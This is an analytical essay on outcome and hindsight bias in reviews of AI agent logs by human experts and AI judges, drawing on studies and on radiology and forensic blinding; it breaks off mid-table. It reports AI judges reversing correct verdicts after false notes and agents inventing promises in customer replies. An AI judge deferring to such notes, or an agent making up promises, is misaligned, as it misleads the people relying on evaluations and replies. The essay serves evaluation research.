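In the anesthesiology study, the researchers had to write plausible alternative injuries. With agent reruns, both endings would be real, so nobody would have to deceive the experts or make an invented ending believable. If an agent succeeds from a given state 30% of the time, five reruns have an 83% chance of producing both a success and a failure. If it succeeds 5% of the time, even 20 reruns have only a 64% chance of producing both.

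ClawTrack suggests that mixed results are common. Wu and colleagues ran each task three times. On the 229 tasks without images or video, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 76.4% at least once but only 46.7% every time, so about 30% of the tasks had both passes and failures. That share could be lower for runs continued from a prefix, since these runs started from the beginning of the task and a later start leaves fewer steps that can vary. A pass also required a high enough process score, so some of the failed runs may have reached the right answer.

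Reruns can vary luck and the agent's later choices, but not facts about the world. In the pilot example, the hypothesis is either true or false, so a well-run larger test will give the same result in every rerun. To test ratings of decision B, researchers would have to invent an ending, as the anesthesiology study did. Reruns are better suited to decisions such as which experiment to run next, when success depends partly on how the agent carries it out.

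Researchers also have to choose how much of the ending to show. If they add only a sentence on whether the run succeeded, everything else stays the same. Showing the full continuation is closer to a real review, but it may also reveal something relevant, such as a defect that was in the dataset all along, and the gap would then include fair criticism as well as outcome bias.

The researchers could avoid most of the difficulty of estimating J by telling all the experts, including those in the no-outcome group, how many reruns succeeded, for example 6 out of 20. If the researchers pick the reported run at random from the successes or the failures, its result gives no further evidence about how good the decision was. J is then zero, and the whole measured gap is bias. The success count serves the same purpose as the stated odds in Baron and Hershey's experiments. Ordinary reviewers don't have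 such a number, so it would be worth running the experiment both with and without it.

### How many experts it would take

To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

people in each group. That is 63 experts per group for d = 0.5 and 175 for d = 0.3, or 189 and 525 in total for a study with three groups.

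In Toubia and colleagues' heart surgery case, ratings averaged 1.66 after success and 0.88 after failure. If equal numbers of people saw each version, their test statistic implies a d of about 0.6. Detecting an effect of that size would take 44 people per group, but their participants were members of the public, and experts reading a detailed log might show a smaller effect.

These numbers of experts are enough to detect a gap, but detecting the bias within it may take many more. Suppose the gap is 0.5 standard deviations and half of it is justified. The bias is then 0.25 standard deviations, and the study needs about 250 experts per group, even if J is known exactly. Comparing one outcome with the no-outcome group takes just as many if success and failure each account for half the gap. The version in which J is zero is therefore attractive for a first study.

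Repeated ratings of the same log raise the numbers further. Ten experts who read the same failed continuation all react to its particular errors, so their ratings carry less information than ratings of ten different failures. If m experts read each continuation, and ρ is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from differences between continuations, the required number of ratings grows by a factor of

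1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With ten readers per continuation and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 1.9, so the required ratings per group rise from 63 to about 120. Showing a one-sentence outcome avoids this problem, because both groups read the same prefix. But the size of the bias may still differ between prefixes, as it did between the parents' four decisions, and adding readers to one prefix doesn't measure the bias on the others. Each expert could rate several prefixes so that fewer experts are needed, though ratings from one person aren't independent either.

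Experts also disagree about agent logs for reasons unrelated to the outcome. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), 22 computer science graduate students looked for the step that caused each failed run to go wrong. When two of them read the same log, they chose the same step in 40.3% of pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. Rating a decision that someone else has picked out is easier, but the ratings will probably be noisy too. If random disagreement doubles the variance of the ratings, the required number of experts also doubles.

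Aiyer and colleagues found that the spread of ratings can depend on the outcome. When the physician made the decision, the standard deviation was 0.84 after success and 1.55 after failure. If experts show the same pattern, a study would gain precision by assigning more of them to the failure group than to the success group.

### The evidence on people who review agent logs

Searches of preprint servers, PubMed and the web in early December 2026 found no published experiment in which researchers randomly assigned outcomes to human experts reading agent logs. An unpublished or obscurely titled study could exist, but for now the size of outcome bias in this setting is unknown.

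The closest experiment is in *Ain't blaming you* (Ismagilova and Ploner, 2025). One participant delegated a risky investment to another, who could make the choice or leave it to an algorithm. The first participant then rewarded or penalized the second, either before or after the outcome was known. Outcome bias was significant whether the person or the algorithm had made the choice, so people seem to judge by results even when a machine makes the decision. But the participants were judging a person for a single investment, and expert reviewers of agent logs have a much richer record to judge.

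In another investment experiment, *Good decision vs. good results*, people knew exactly how their agent had invested, so they could learn nothing more about the decision from the outcome. They were still more satisfied with an agent who ignored their requested investment level and got lucky than with one who followed it and lost. But satisfaction differs from a rating of decision quality, because people may simply be pleased to have more money.

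Current reviews of agent logs can't show how much knowing the outcome biases judgment, because they don't compare people who know the outcome with people who don't. The students who worked on *LongRCA Bench* saw the evaluator's verdict, and the final dataset contains only failed runs. *CodeTracer* (2026) gives its annotators the reference solution and has special rules for runs that pass all the tests, such as counting a wrong patch that the agent later replaces as trial and error. Annotators label a step incorrect by default if its correctness is unclear. The labels therefore depend partly on the outcome by design, which may suit a study of why runs fail but makes them hard to use for measuring bias.

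Some reviewers judge decisions without seeing the outcome. Wu and colleagues had three human experts score 50 turns, showing them only the log up to and including each turn. The process grader's scores correlated at 0.912 with the experts' average. In *OptionWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI personal assistants, the AI reviewers didn't receive the outcome labels, and software matched their reviews with the outcomes only after the reviews were final. Either procedure could supply the no-outcome group for an experiment, but the groups that see a success or a failure are still missing.

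Researchers have tested AI judges by adding a claim about the outcome to a log. In an example from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge found strong evidence in a database that the agent had succeeded, but deferred to an expert's claim that the agent had failed.

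## AI judges that are told whether the agent succeeded

An AI judge is a language model that grades an agent's log. Several research teams have varied the information they give AI judges, including whether the agent succeeded. Because an AI judge has no memory of earlier gradings, researchers can have it grade the same log twice, using prompts that differ only in whether they include the outcome, and compare the grades. The outcome may not affect AI judges' grades as it affects people's, but any effect matters to human reviewers because an AI judge often grades a log before any expert reads it.

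### What AI judges pass on to experts

Dubois and colleagues describe using language models as scanners, which search logs for a pattern and select matching passages for people to review. Pilditch and colleagues' Transect tool combines facts taken directly from the log with labels from AI judges, and one of its scanners gives each sub-agent's work a single label. If the outcome influenced which passages or labels the judge chose, an expert who never learns the outcome could still be biased by it.

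*Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) compared scanners' flags with human grades and found that they broadly agreed, but performance varied a lot between models and between scanners. A scanner for tool failures could barely tell flawed logs from sound ones when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The questions people ask AI judges can also reveal the outcome. Dubois and colleagues suggest asking a model why an agent failed, or where it departed from a standard solution. Both questions are useful for debugging, but the first presupposes that the agent failed.

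### One set of logs, four sets of evidence

*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) measured how an AI judge's scores change when it learns the agent's result. The agents, built on small open models, wrote tests for software bugs. Each agent got a Python project with an unfixed bug, a description of the bug, and up to 14 actions for reading files, trying out tests and submitting one. A good test fails while the bug is there and passes once someone fixes it. The agents worked on 158 tasks from seven projects and produced 1,255 logs.

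Each submitted test had a visible result and a hidden one. The visible result showed whether the test ran and whether it failed on the buggy code, as it should. To pass the hidden check, the test also had to pass on the fixed code and keep failing after an unrelated change. In 722 of the 1,255 runs, the agent submitted a test that ran and failed on the buggy code. Only 208 of these tests passed the hidden check, because most of the others had failed on the buggy code for reasons unrelated to the bug.

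The main judge, the open model Qwen3-32B, rated each log from 1 to 5 on grounding, reproduction, attribution, specificity and recovery, and the researchers averaged the five ratings. They asked it to judge the quality of the work and did not ask for a prediction. It graded the logs under four conditions using the same rubric.

To see how well the scores matched the hidden results, Yan and colleagues used a measure called AUC (area under the curve). Pick one log at random from the 208 that passed the hidden check and one from the 1,047 that did not. The AUC is the probability that the first log has the higher score, with ties counting as half:

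AUC = P(S_pass > S_fail) + ½ P(S_pass = S_fail).

Random scores give an AUC of 0.5. A judge that scores every passing log above every other log gets 1.

| What the judge saw | AUC | Change from the log alone (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The log alone | 0.728 | – |
| The log and the reference solution | 0.744 | +0.016 (−0.012 to +0.043) |
| The log without its tool outputs | 0.718 | −0.010 (−0.070 to +0.050) |
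| The log and the visible verdict | 0.831 | +0.103 (+0.061 to +0.149) |

Only the verdict made a clear difference. It also raised the AUC by 0.071 for a smaller judge that reasoned before scoring. According to Yan and colleagues, evaluation software already in use shows judges the verdict or the reference solution by default.

### Why better prediction isn't better judgment

The jump from 0.728 to 0.831 might suggest that the judge understood the logs better once it had the verdict. But all 208 tests that passed the hidden check were among the 722 that had visibly run and failed, so the verdict is a good predictor by itself. Imagine a scorer that never opens a log and gives 1 to every test that ran and failed and 0 to everything else. Of the 1,047 logs that didn't pass the hidden check, it puts 533 below all the passing logs and ties the other 514 with them. Its AUC is

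(533 + 0.5 × 514) / 1,047 ≈ 0.75.

That is already higher than the AUC of the judge that read every log without the verdict. (Yan and colleagues get a lower figure for the verdict, 0.668, from a statistical model that had to predict results for projects it wasn't fitted to.)

A judge would only have to break those ties correctly about 66% of the time to get from 0.75 to 0.83. The main judge could do about that well without the verdict. Yan and colleagues found 46 pairs of logs in which the same agent model attempted the same task and got the same visible verdict but opposite hidden results. The log-only score was higher for the log that passed the hidden check in 26 pairs, lower in 9 and tied in 11. Counting ties as half, the score was correct about 68% of the time.

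So the judge could have gained all its extra accuracy by building the verdict into its scores, without reading the logs any better. The comparison is rough because the 46 pairs are a small and unusual sample, but a check by Yan and colleagues also supports this explanation. They gave a statistical model the log-only score and the verdict, and the model did not clearly improve when they added the score from the judge that had seen the verdict.

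If knowing whether the agent succeeded influences a judge's process scores, that is a problem for anyone who reports them beside success rates. The scores look more valid because they correlate better with later results, but they partly repeat what the evaluator already knows.

AUC also measures agreement with a later result, which is different from decision quality. Of the five ratings, specificity predicted the hidden check best (0.753) and recovery hardly predicted it (0.517). Recovery is the only rating that doesn't overlap with the definition of the hidden check. An evaluator who chose ratings by their AUC would drop it, even though it is probably the closest to what reviewers of research decisions want to know, which is whether the agent responded sensibly when something went wrong.

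The study shows that the verdict affected the scores, but not that the judge gave it too much weight. Every verdict was true, and a submitted test that doesn't run is fair evidence of poor work, so some of the change was justified. The study can't separate that part from any bias.

### Tool outputs, early actions and limits

Removing the tool outputs leaves the agent's account of its work, which may include how its trial tests went. Yan and colleagues warn that a judge whose scores don't drop when the outputs are removed may be relying on that account. The effect also depended on the judge. A 14-billion-parameter model, less than half the size of the main judge, lost 0.047 of AUC without the outputs (0.005 to 0.089).

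The judge's score was also informative when the judge had read only the first 4 of the 14 allowed actions. It improved prediction of the hidden result by 0.061 over a baseline from the same part of the log. This figure comes without a margin of error, but it suggests that a judge can learn something useful about a run before there is a final verdict to influence it.

The main judge's reading of the whole log added information that the verdict lacked. Its log-only score raised AUC by 0.050 over a baseline that used the verdict and the cost of the run. Simple counts, such as how many files the agent read, could provide most of this gain. The four smaller judges showed no clear gain.

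These models are far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. Two of the seven projects produced 91% of the tests that passed the hidden check. The judge gave each log an overall score and did not rate individual decisions, such as whether to drop a hypothesis. A frontier model reading a research log could be more or less sensitive to the verdict than Qwen3-32B was.

### False reports of success and failure

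*Grounded but Not Immune*, also from November 2026, tested stronger judges and gave them tools to check the agent's work, for example by running code or querying a database. Four judges decided whether agents had succeeded on tasks from five datasets. They then judged the same logs again with a short note that contradicted their first verdict, so the note was false whenever that verdict was right.

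The false notes overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges without a note, at 76%, but its accuracy fell to 47% when a false note accompanied every verdict it had got right. Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy fell from about 75% to 67%.

The note still misled judges that could check the facts. The two Claude judges changed correct verdicts more often when they had investigated for longer. In 67% to 75% of these harmful changes, the judge had already reached the right conclusion and then went along with the note, according to a panel of three AI models that included Opus 4.7 itself. Sometimes the judge kept the same facts but read them more harshly. In one case it confirmed that the agent had moved all 21 files, then called some of the placements debatable and marked a requirement as unmet. Participants in Baron and Hershey's card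 experiment similarly read the same facts more harshly after learning that a player had lost.

False notes of failure did more harm than false notes of success on four of the five datasets. On file-organizing tasks, for instance, false notes of failure led judges to reverse 50% of their correct verdicts, compared with 18% for false notes of success. The exception was SWE-bench Verified, a set of software bugs, where the logs often contain passing tests that may make a false note of failure less convincing.

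The notes also helped the judges correct some mistakes. With them, Sonnet 4.6 corrected 81 wrong verdicts but changed 78 right ones to wrong, so its overall accuracy stayed almost the same. Across the four judges, about a third of the corrections came from the note leading the judge to make a decisive check it had skipped the first time. The researchers therefore want judges that weigh such information properly, and they advise against simply hiding it.

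The researchers also tried a one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts. For Sonnet 4.6, it cut harmful changes from 18% to 5%, but also helpful ones from 30% to 12%. The instruction had a larger effect than such warnings have had on hindsight bias in people, although the researchers wrote it knowing what kind of note to expect.

This study used a false note instead of a true outcome, which limits what it can show about outcome bias. The note had no bearing on the correct verdict, so changing a correct verdict because of it is always a mistake. A true outcome is real evidence and may deserve some weight. The judges also had to decide whether the agent succeeded, which they could learn directly from a true report of the outcome. They could judge the quality of a decision from such a report only partly, or not at all.

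Some of the effect also came from deference to the note's supposed author. A bare test result might have more or less influence. A direct test would use the rerun experiment proposed earlier, with AI judges in place of experts. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines a related risk, that a judge shown an earlier score will move its own score toward it.

### Judges that have the right answer

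Yan and colleagues had expected that showing a judge the reference solution would do the most harm, but it made no clear difference. A reference answer did much more harm in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?*, where the work was closer to research. Agents analyzed data from single cells to answer multiple-choice biology questions, and the researchers edited some of the data files so that the evidence supported a different option. One question asked which gene marks endothelial cells, which line blood vessels. The researchers swapped the measurements of the correct gene, PECAM1, with those of another option, PAX7, so an agent that relied on the data should have answered PAX7.

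Two AI judges, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, graded condensed logs of these runs. They had the original reference answer but were not told about the edits. The AUC, which here measures how often a run that followed the edited evidence outscored one that did not, was 0.12 for Claude and 0.10 for GPT. Both judges therefore usually gave the higher score to the agent that had ignored its data. When the instructions added that matching the reference was not enough, the AUC rose to 0.83 for Claude and 0.73 for GPT.

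In this study, a high AUC indicates a kind of good judgment, because the researchers knew which answer the edited data supported. A scientist might reasonably distrust data that contradict well-known biology, and a judge could give an agent credit for that, but in most of the runs where the agent kept the old answer, it never mentioned a conflict.

The two studies probably disagree because their references gave the judges different information. A multiple-choice answer shows immediately whether the agent was right, while a bug fix doesn't directly show whether the agent's test will pass the hidden check. The references also differed in accuracy, since the bug fix was correct but the old answer no longer matched the edited data. In addition, the biology judges had to report whether the agent's answer matched the reference, which may have made the match more prominent.

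Human experts can be in the same position as the biology judges. A reviewer who has already worked on the agent's question reads the log with a reference answer in mind. If the agent's data supported a different answer, the reviewer may mark the agent down for following the data.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists nine biases of AI judges. One is "fallacy oversight", in which a judge ignores errors in the reasoning and looks only at whether the final result is correct. A judge might do this because it can't see the reasoning or because its instructions focus on the result.

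*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) separated these two causes with a simulated customer-support desk. The test set had 100 correct runs and 300 runs with one planted error each, such as a refund issued without checking that the customer was eligible. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the matching correct run.

A judge that saw only the customer's request and the final reply could not tell these 200 errors from the matching correct runs, because the text it read was the same for both. It flagged 34% to 76% of the errors, depending on the type, and flagged those correct runs just as often. When the same model saw the full log and had to check each step, it flagged all 200 errors and none of the 100 correct runs.

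Mohammadi then showed the judge every step but told it to judge only the reply. The gap between its flag rates for faulty and correct runs fell from 100 percentage points to 69. It still caught every refund made for the wrong amount or without the eligibility check, but only 6 of 50 cases where the agent had looked up the order again instead of reading the refund policy. So a judge can have the whole log and still miss bad steps if it is told to focus on the final result.

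Neither the reply-only judge nor the step-checking judge reliably caught promises the agent invented in its reply. The study's percentages won't apply to research logs, because it used two small models and one simulated workplace, and because a bad research decision is much harder to recognize than a skipped eligibility check.

The comparison with correct runs is still worth copying, because an evaluator who tests a judge only on failed runs can't tell whether it finds mistakes or flags every run. Without the comparison, the reply-only judge would have seemed to catch about half of the hidden errors. In Mohammadi's study, an even smaller judge flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

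### Outcomes assigned by chance

The AI experiment closest to Baron and Hershey's design tested how models learn from a run, not how they grade it. For *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) created 256 tasks in which an agent chose between two tools with known records, one that had worked 80% to 93% of the time and one that had worked 50% to 70%. Nakayashiki assigned the outcome of a previous run, and a model wrote a lesson from that run. A fresh session of the same model then received the tools' records, the previous result and the lesson, and chose a tool for the next run.

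After the better tool had failed by chance, the new session chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, compared with 0.4% when it had an irrelevant note instead of the lesson. Lucky successes of the worse tool had almost no effect. Some of the switching after failures may be defensible, because the effect was about four times as large in tasks with no statement in the record that failures were independent. In those tasks, a recent failure could have been a sign of a fault.

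Six of the 11 models showed a clear effect. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39% of the time after an unlucky failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol also showed no hindsight bias in Jhang's study when the prompt told them to ignore the result. This is encouraging for evaluators who use those models as judges. But choosing between two tools with known success rates is much easier than judging a research decision, and a model that chooses the better tool could still give an unlucky agent a lower grade.

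Nakayashiki also tested two changes to the lesson-writing instructions. The first added three sentences telling the model to judge the decision only on what was known before the outcome, which reduced choices of the worse tool from 11.6% to 7.5%. The second replaced the separate instructions for successes and failures with one neutral instruction, which reduced the figure to 3.1%. This version also told the model it could say that nothing needed to change, which may explain part of the improvement. Evaluators who now ask an AI judge why a run failed could instead ask it the same neutral question about the agent's decisions for every log.

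## Hiding the result, and revealing it after a first rating

Asking people to ignore a result does little, so the obvious alternative is to mask it, which means hiding it while leaving the rest of the log readable. Deleting the score is not enough, because the agent keeps reacting to its results for the rest of the run, and those reactions can reveal the outcome.

### What to remove

Evaluators must first choose which decision the reviewer will rate, since the outcome of one decision is often the evidence for the next. In the pilot example, the null result on the small dataset is the outcome of decision A (running the small test) and most of what the agent knew at decision B (dropping the hypothesis). A reviewer therefore needs the null result to rate B but shouldn't see it when rating A. One reviewer can rate both decisions by finishing the rating of A before reading the result.

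Everything the agent saw before the decision stays in the log. After that point, the outcome can turn up in many places.

| Where the outcome appears | How to mask it |
| --- | --- |
| The grader's score and comments | Delete them |
| Metrics in tool outputs and tables | Replace every value with the same neutral marker |
| Plots | Remove the image and keep a plain description of what it plots |
| The agent's comments on its results | Cut them, or replace "accuracy improved again" with "the run finished" |
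| Later plans and actions | Cut those that only make sense after one outcome |
| The final report | Keep the methods, and remove the title, abstract, results and conclusions |
| Copies in file names, sub-agents' reports and compaction summaries | Search for them and treat them the same way |

Successful and failed runs need the same masking. If only the failed runs have long gaps, reviewers will soon learn that a gap means failure. Whoever does the masking also knows how the run ended and may cut differently because of it, so it is safer to write the rules for what to cut before looking at any outcomes.

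### How later steps give the result away

Suppose that in the pilot example the agent runs the larger test some hours after decision B, and an editor removes every number from the record of that test. If the hypothesis was right, the agent then repeats the test with three random seeds, tries a second dataset and outlines a paper about the hypothesis. If it was wrong, the agent deletes the code and starts reading about something else. A reviewer who sees these later actions can immediately tell whether the hypothesis was right.

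The editor could cut these steps too, but that would leave hardly anything after decision B, so masking would be nearly the same as truncating the log. Rewriting them as "the agent continued its work" has a similar drawback, because the reviewer would then be reading the editor's summary. Even thorough removal of results may change little, as Yan and colleagues found when they removed the tool outputs from the logs their main AI judge read.

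Masking works best when the outcome arrives after the agent has stopped. The rejections in the shadow evaluation study are an example. Human graders decided them once the runs were over, so the team could have kept them from the log readers without editing anything. (The agents' own internal reviews, mostly weak rejects, would still have been a hint.)

### Asking reviewers to guess

To check for leaks, evaluators can ask reviewers of masked logs to guess whether each run succeeded. If half the runs succeeded, random guesses will be right 50% of the time. Reviewers who are right 70% of the time are then

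(0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40,

or 40% of the way from chance to certainty. Reviewers would get the same score if 40% of the logs gave the outcome away completely and they tossed a coin for the rest, since 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.50 = 0.70. They would also get it if every log leaked a little. An editor can fix a few bad logs, but a small leak in every log probably means that the editing rules are too weak, so it's worth looking at the guesses log by log.

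The 50% baseline has to change when successes and failures aren't equally common. If 80% of the runs failed, a reviewer who always guesses failure is right 80% of the time without reading anything.

This check overstates leakage if good decisions succeed more often than poor ones. Suppose half the decisions are good, and good decisions succeed 70% of the time and poor ones 30%. A reviewer who sees no trace of the outcome can still judge every decision correctly, guess success for the good ones and failure for the poor ones, and be right 70% of the time. The formula would give 40% leakage for this reviewer instead of zero.

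A fairer baseline comes from a second group of reviewers who read only the prefix, where there is no later material to leak. If they guess right 62% of the time, the leakage from the rest of the masked log is

(0.70 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) ≈ 0.21.

Reviewers should guess the outcome after rating the decision, because asking them to guess draws their attention to the outcome. But a reviewer who has just given a low rating may guess that the decision failed just to be consistent. Evaluators can ask which passage prompted the guess. The passage is a leak if the reviewer points to something the agent did after the decision, but not if the reviewer points to a weakness in the decision itself.

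The check also needs a fair number of guesses. With 50 independent guesses, 70% correct is compatible with a true rate from about 57% to 83%, which means leakage of 15% to 65%. With 300 guesses, the leakage range narrows to roughly 30% to 50%. A language model could cheaply do a first round, guessing the outcome of every masked log and quoting the lines it relied on. This would be a strict test, because the model may pick up traces that no human reviewer would notice.

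### Hiding outcomes from radiologists

Some of the most direct tests of masking, which medical researchers call "blinding", come from breast cancer screening. An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due. After such a diagnosis, radiologists review the earlier mammogram and judge whether the original reader missed something. They know the woman turned out to have cancer, unless someone hides the diagnosis from them.

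Ciatto, Catarzi and colleagues (2007), in *Interval breast cancers in screening*, had six radiologists review 100 mammograms three times, with more information each time. Twenty of the mammograms came before an interval cancer and 80 were normal.

| What the radiologists knew | Interval cancers they called a screening error | Interval cancers they said showed minimal signs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing about which women had cancer | 24% | 6% |
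| Partial information | 33% | 10% |
| Full information | 42% | 20% |

Full information raised the share of supposed errors by 18 percentage points. No group repeated the review without new information, so some of the increase may come from looking at the same films a second and third time.

The 24% in the masked review can't be taken as the true error rate either. The radiologists also reported a screening error in 19% of the normal mammograms, so much of the 24% may reflect a general readiness to find fault. Masking made the radiologists less harsh but not reliable, since they agreed only slightly with one another in the masked review (a kappa of 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

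Radiologists in a masked review still know that they are reviewing old cases. Gordon, Borugian and Warren-Burhenne (2006) tested whether this matters in *A True Screening Environment for Review of Interval Breast Cancers*. Their center's standard review mixed 17 to 20 interval cancers with 80 normal screens, and the radiologists knew it was a special review. In the experiment, three radiologists read 21 interval cancer films without knowing that the films were part of a review. The researchers had changed the films' identifiers and added them to the radiologists' daily work, never more than one at a time.

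Reviewers who didn't know which cases had ended badly classified 3 of the 21 cancers as missed, compared with 6 in the standard review. A difference of three cancers could easily be due to chance. If it is real, hiding the outcomes reduces the bias but doesn't remove it, because being asked to review cases still suggests to reviewers that something may have gone wrong.

Hugh and Dekker quote a radiologist who says that when films come from a lawyer, the only question is "what was missed on these films?" They also cite Austin, a pathologist, who points out that experts reviewing cell samples for a lawsuit have more time than in routine work and no reason to worry about false alarms. Austin recommends mixing the disputed slides with many others and giving them all to pathologists who don't know the outcome or that there may be a lawsuit. Hugh and Dekker call this "utopian" and report that Australian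 lawyers almost never arrange it.

A more recent study seems to have found the opposite. Moshina, Gräwingholt and colleagues (2024), in *Digital breast tomosynthesis in mammographic screening*, asked five radiologists to read 239 screening exams without knowing what later happened to the women. Among the exams of women whose cancer was found at the next screening, at least two radiologists marked something suspicious in 42.9%. When the same radiologists discussed these cases with full information, they classified only 18.7% as missed.

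This doesn't show that knowing the outcome made the informed group lenient. In the masked reading, a mark of "probably benign" was enough to count, while the informed group required an obvious finding at the site of the cancer. The informed group also discussed only exams that at least one masked reader had marked. Among women who stayed healthy, 47.8% of exams were also marked by at least two radiologists. Without those exams for comparison, the 42.9% figure would have looked like strong evidence of missed cancers.

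Reviews of agent logs need the same kind of comparison. If evaluators select only decisions that look suspicious, reviewers will work out that something is wrong with each of them. Adding randomly chosen decisions from both successful and failed runs makes that inference less reliable and shows how often reviewers criticize ordinary decisions. An evaluator could go further and, like Gordon and colleagues, add an old decision to the queue of an expert who approves agents' plans during live runs.

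### Hiding the lawsuit from expert witnesses

In 2010, Richard Semelka and colleagues at the University of North Carolina compared radiologists' readings of CT scans with those of paid expert witnesses, according to HealthDay's *Blinded Radiologists, Expert Witnesses Differ in Conclusions*. They sent six scans to 31 radiologists who knew nothing about the patients' outcomes or any legal dispute. One scan came from a settled lawsuit in which expert witnesses had identified three critical findings. Nineteen of the radiologists reported one of these, a fracture in the spine. None reported the other two, a fractured vertebra higher up and a 1 mm widening of some joints in the spine.

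The radiologists weren't careless, since 30 of the 31 reported every finding in a similar trauma case that had not led to a lawsuit. The expert witnesses may have been right that the fractures were there, but a competent radiologist should not be expected to report a finding that 31 radiologists overlook. An agent's decisions should be judged by the same standard.

The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from knowing the outcome. The expert witnesses also knew about the lawsuit and worked for one side of it, and the researchers had no group of independent radiologists who knew only how the patient fared.

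In the emergency medicine experiments, the researchers could hide an outcome by deleting a sentence or two. Radiologists can also read an old film without seeing the outcome, since nothing on the film depends on what happened later. A masked agent log usually still contains traces of the result, so masking will probably remove less of the bias.

### Controlling the order of evidence

Forensic scientists have a related problem, though the information they need to hide is usually about the suspect. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners looked again at prints they had already judged, after researchers led them to believe that the suspect had confessed or had a verified alibi. The examiners changed 17% of their earlier judgments. A systematic review cited in *The effects of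 contextual bias on face recognition decisions* found 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines that showed an influence of confirmation bias.

Some information is necessary even though it can bias an examiner, such as a suspect's fingerprint in a comparison. In linear sequential unmasking, examiners start with the evidence from the crime and see the suspect's material only later, which stops them from searching the evidence for features they already expect. According to *Biased and Biasing*, the FBI's laboratory moved toward a linear approach partly because circular reasoning had contributed to its wrongful identification of Mayfield.

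An expanded version of the method covers other kinds of expert judgment. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* gives the example of a handwriting expert, who should form an opinion of the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. Examiners should begin with the information that is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. For an agent log, that would mean reading the evidence the agent had first, then its reasoning and choice, and the outcome last.

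The fingerprint experiment shows that irrelevant information can sway experts, but not how much of that bias sequential unmasking removes. Measuring that would require comparing examiners who follow the procedure with examiners who don't.

### What masking loses

Irrelevant information can lead crime laboratory examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes how Bill Thompson modeled the decision process mathematically and found that this can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. He was responding to a persistent objection to withholding information from examiners, that context makes their decisions more accurate.

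Thompson's reply covers information that is irrelevant to the examiner's task, but a result in an agent log is sometimes relevant because it can expose a bug or a false assumption that the agent could have caught. Suppose an agent's classifier scores 100% on a task where the best earlier method scored 70%. An expert would suspect that test data had leaked into the training set, and would check how the agent split the data. If a neutral marker replaces the score, the expert may not check the split.

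The same can happen in the pilot example. The larger test might fail at first because a third of the labels are blank, and the agent might then find that the small dataset has the same defect. A reviewer who learns this has a good reason to criticize decision B, whether or not the hypothesis was right, as long as the agent could have noticed the blanks by opening the file.

Masking also prevents the reviewer from judging how the agent read its result. An agent that treats an inconclusive test as proof has made a serious mistake, and nobody can see it without the test's output. The agents in the shadow evaluation study made mistakes of this kind when they rejected hypotheses after weak tests. Hiding only the later outcome keeps these mistakes visible at decisions like B, where the result in question came first. Mistakes in reading the final result disappear completely. (Ending the log at the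 decision loses this too, along with everything else that came later.)

### Two-stage review

Two-stage review recovers most of these losses by delaying the outcome. It works as follows:

1. The reviewer reads the masked log, rates each chosen decision, writes down reasons and guesses the outcome.
2. The evaluator locks these answers so that nobody can change them.
3. The reviewer sees the outcome and the unmasked log, rates the same decisions again and explains every change.

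If a run contains several decisions to rate, the reviewer should give each one a first rating before learning the run's outcome. A reviewer who learns the outcome sooner can't give a masked rating of the remaining decisions.

Breast cancer researchers have used staged reviews for decades. In *Radiological review of interval cancers in an Australian mammographic screening programme* (2000), Cawson, Amos and Kavanagh had five radiologists read a mixture of cases without being told the outcomes. From these readings, they judged that 38% of the interval cancers were potentially detectable at screening. In a second review, with full information, 41% were classified as false negatives and another 16% as showing minimal signs. They used the masked stage to estimate what was detectable, and valued the informed stage for classifying cases further and helping radiologists improve. Evaluators could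 likewise use the first ratings to score an agent and the second to find out how to fix it.

Some staged reviews hide very little. In *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, two radiologists looked at each screening exam before seeing the later diagnostic images "to limit hindsight bias". But every case in the review was an interval cancer, so the radiologists could assume there was a tumor, even though they didn't yet know where it was. The equivalent for agent logs would be hiding how a run failed from reviewers who already know that it failed.

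### An AI judge that rates before and after

In *Learning What to Investigate Next* (October 2026), Samanta, Efroni and colleagues apply two-stage review to research agents. One part of their agent decides what to investigate next and writes a work order, and the other part carries it out. They trained the first part and compared the trained and untrained versions on 400 matched pairs of runs. There were four kinds of task: finding equations that fit data, inferring physical laws from simulated experiments, improving small neural networks, and recovering causal graphs.

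During a run, the agent gets proxy feedback, such as its score on validation data. A separate evaluation scores the final submission. The agent never sees that score and can't react to it, so the final outcome is easy to hide from the experts.

Samanta and colleagues first gave the judge, GPT-5.5, the work orders, the reports on each investigation and the proxy feedback for both runs. They withheld the final scores and which version of the agent produced each run. The judge recorded how each agent responded to evidence, and whether its next action could resolve an uncertainty that was visible at the time. Samanta and colleagues then locked this assessment and returned it to the judge with the final scores. The judge rated separately whether a decision was reasonable when the agent made it and whether it ended up helping or hurting. It also judged which agent's decisions had contributed more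 to its own run's final result.

The judge chose the trained version in 203 pairs and the untrained version in 131, and the other 66 were tied or unclear. The trained version won 60.8% of the clear verdicts.

These verdicts probably depend heavily on the outcomes. Samanta and colleagues report the final scores for each pair in three of the four kinds of task, but not for the causal graphs. Subtracting the causal graph verdicts from the totals leaves the same 300 pairs in both rows below.

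| 300 pairs | Trained version | Untrained version | Tied or unclear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
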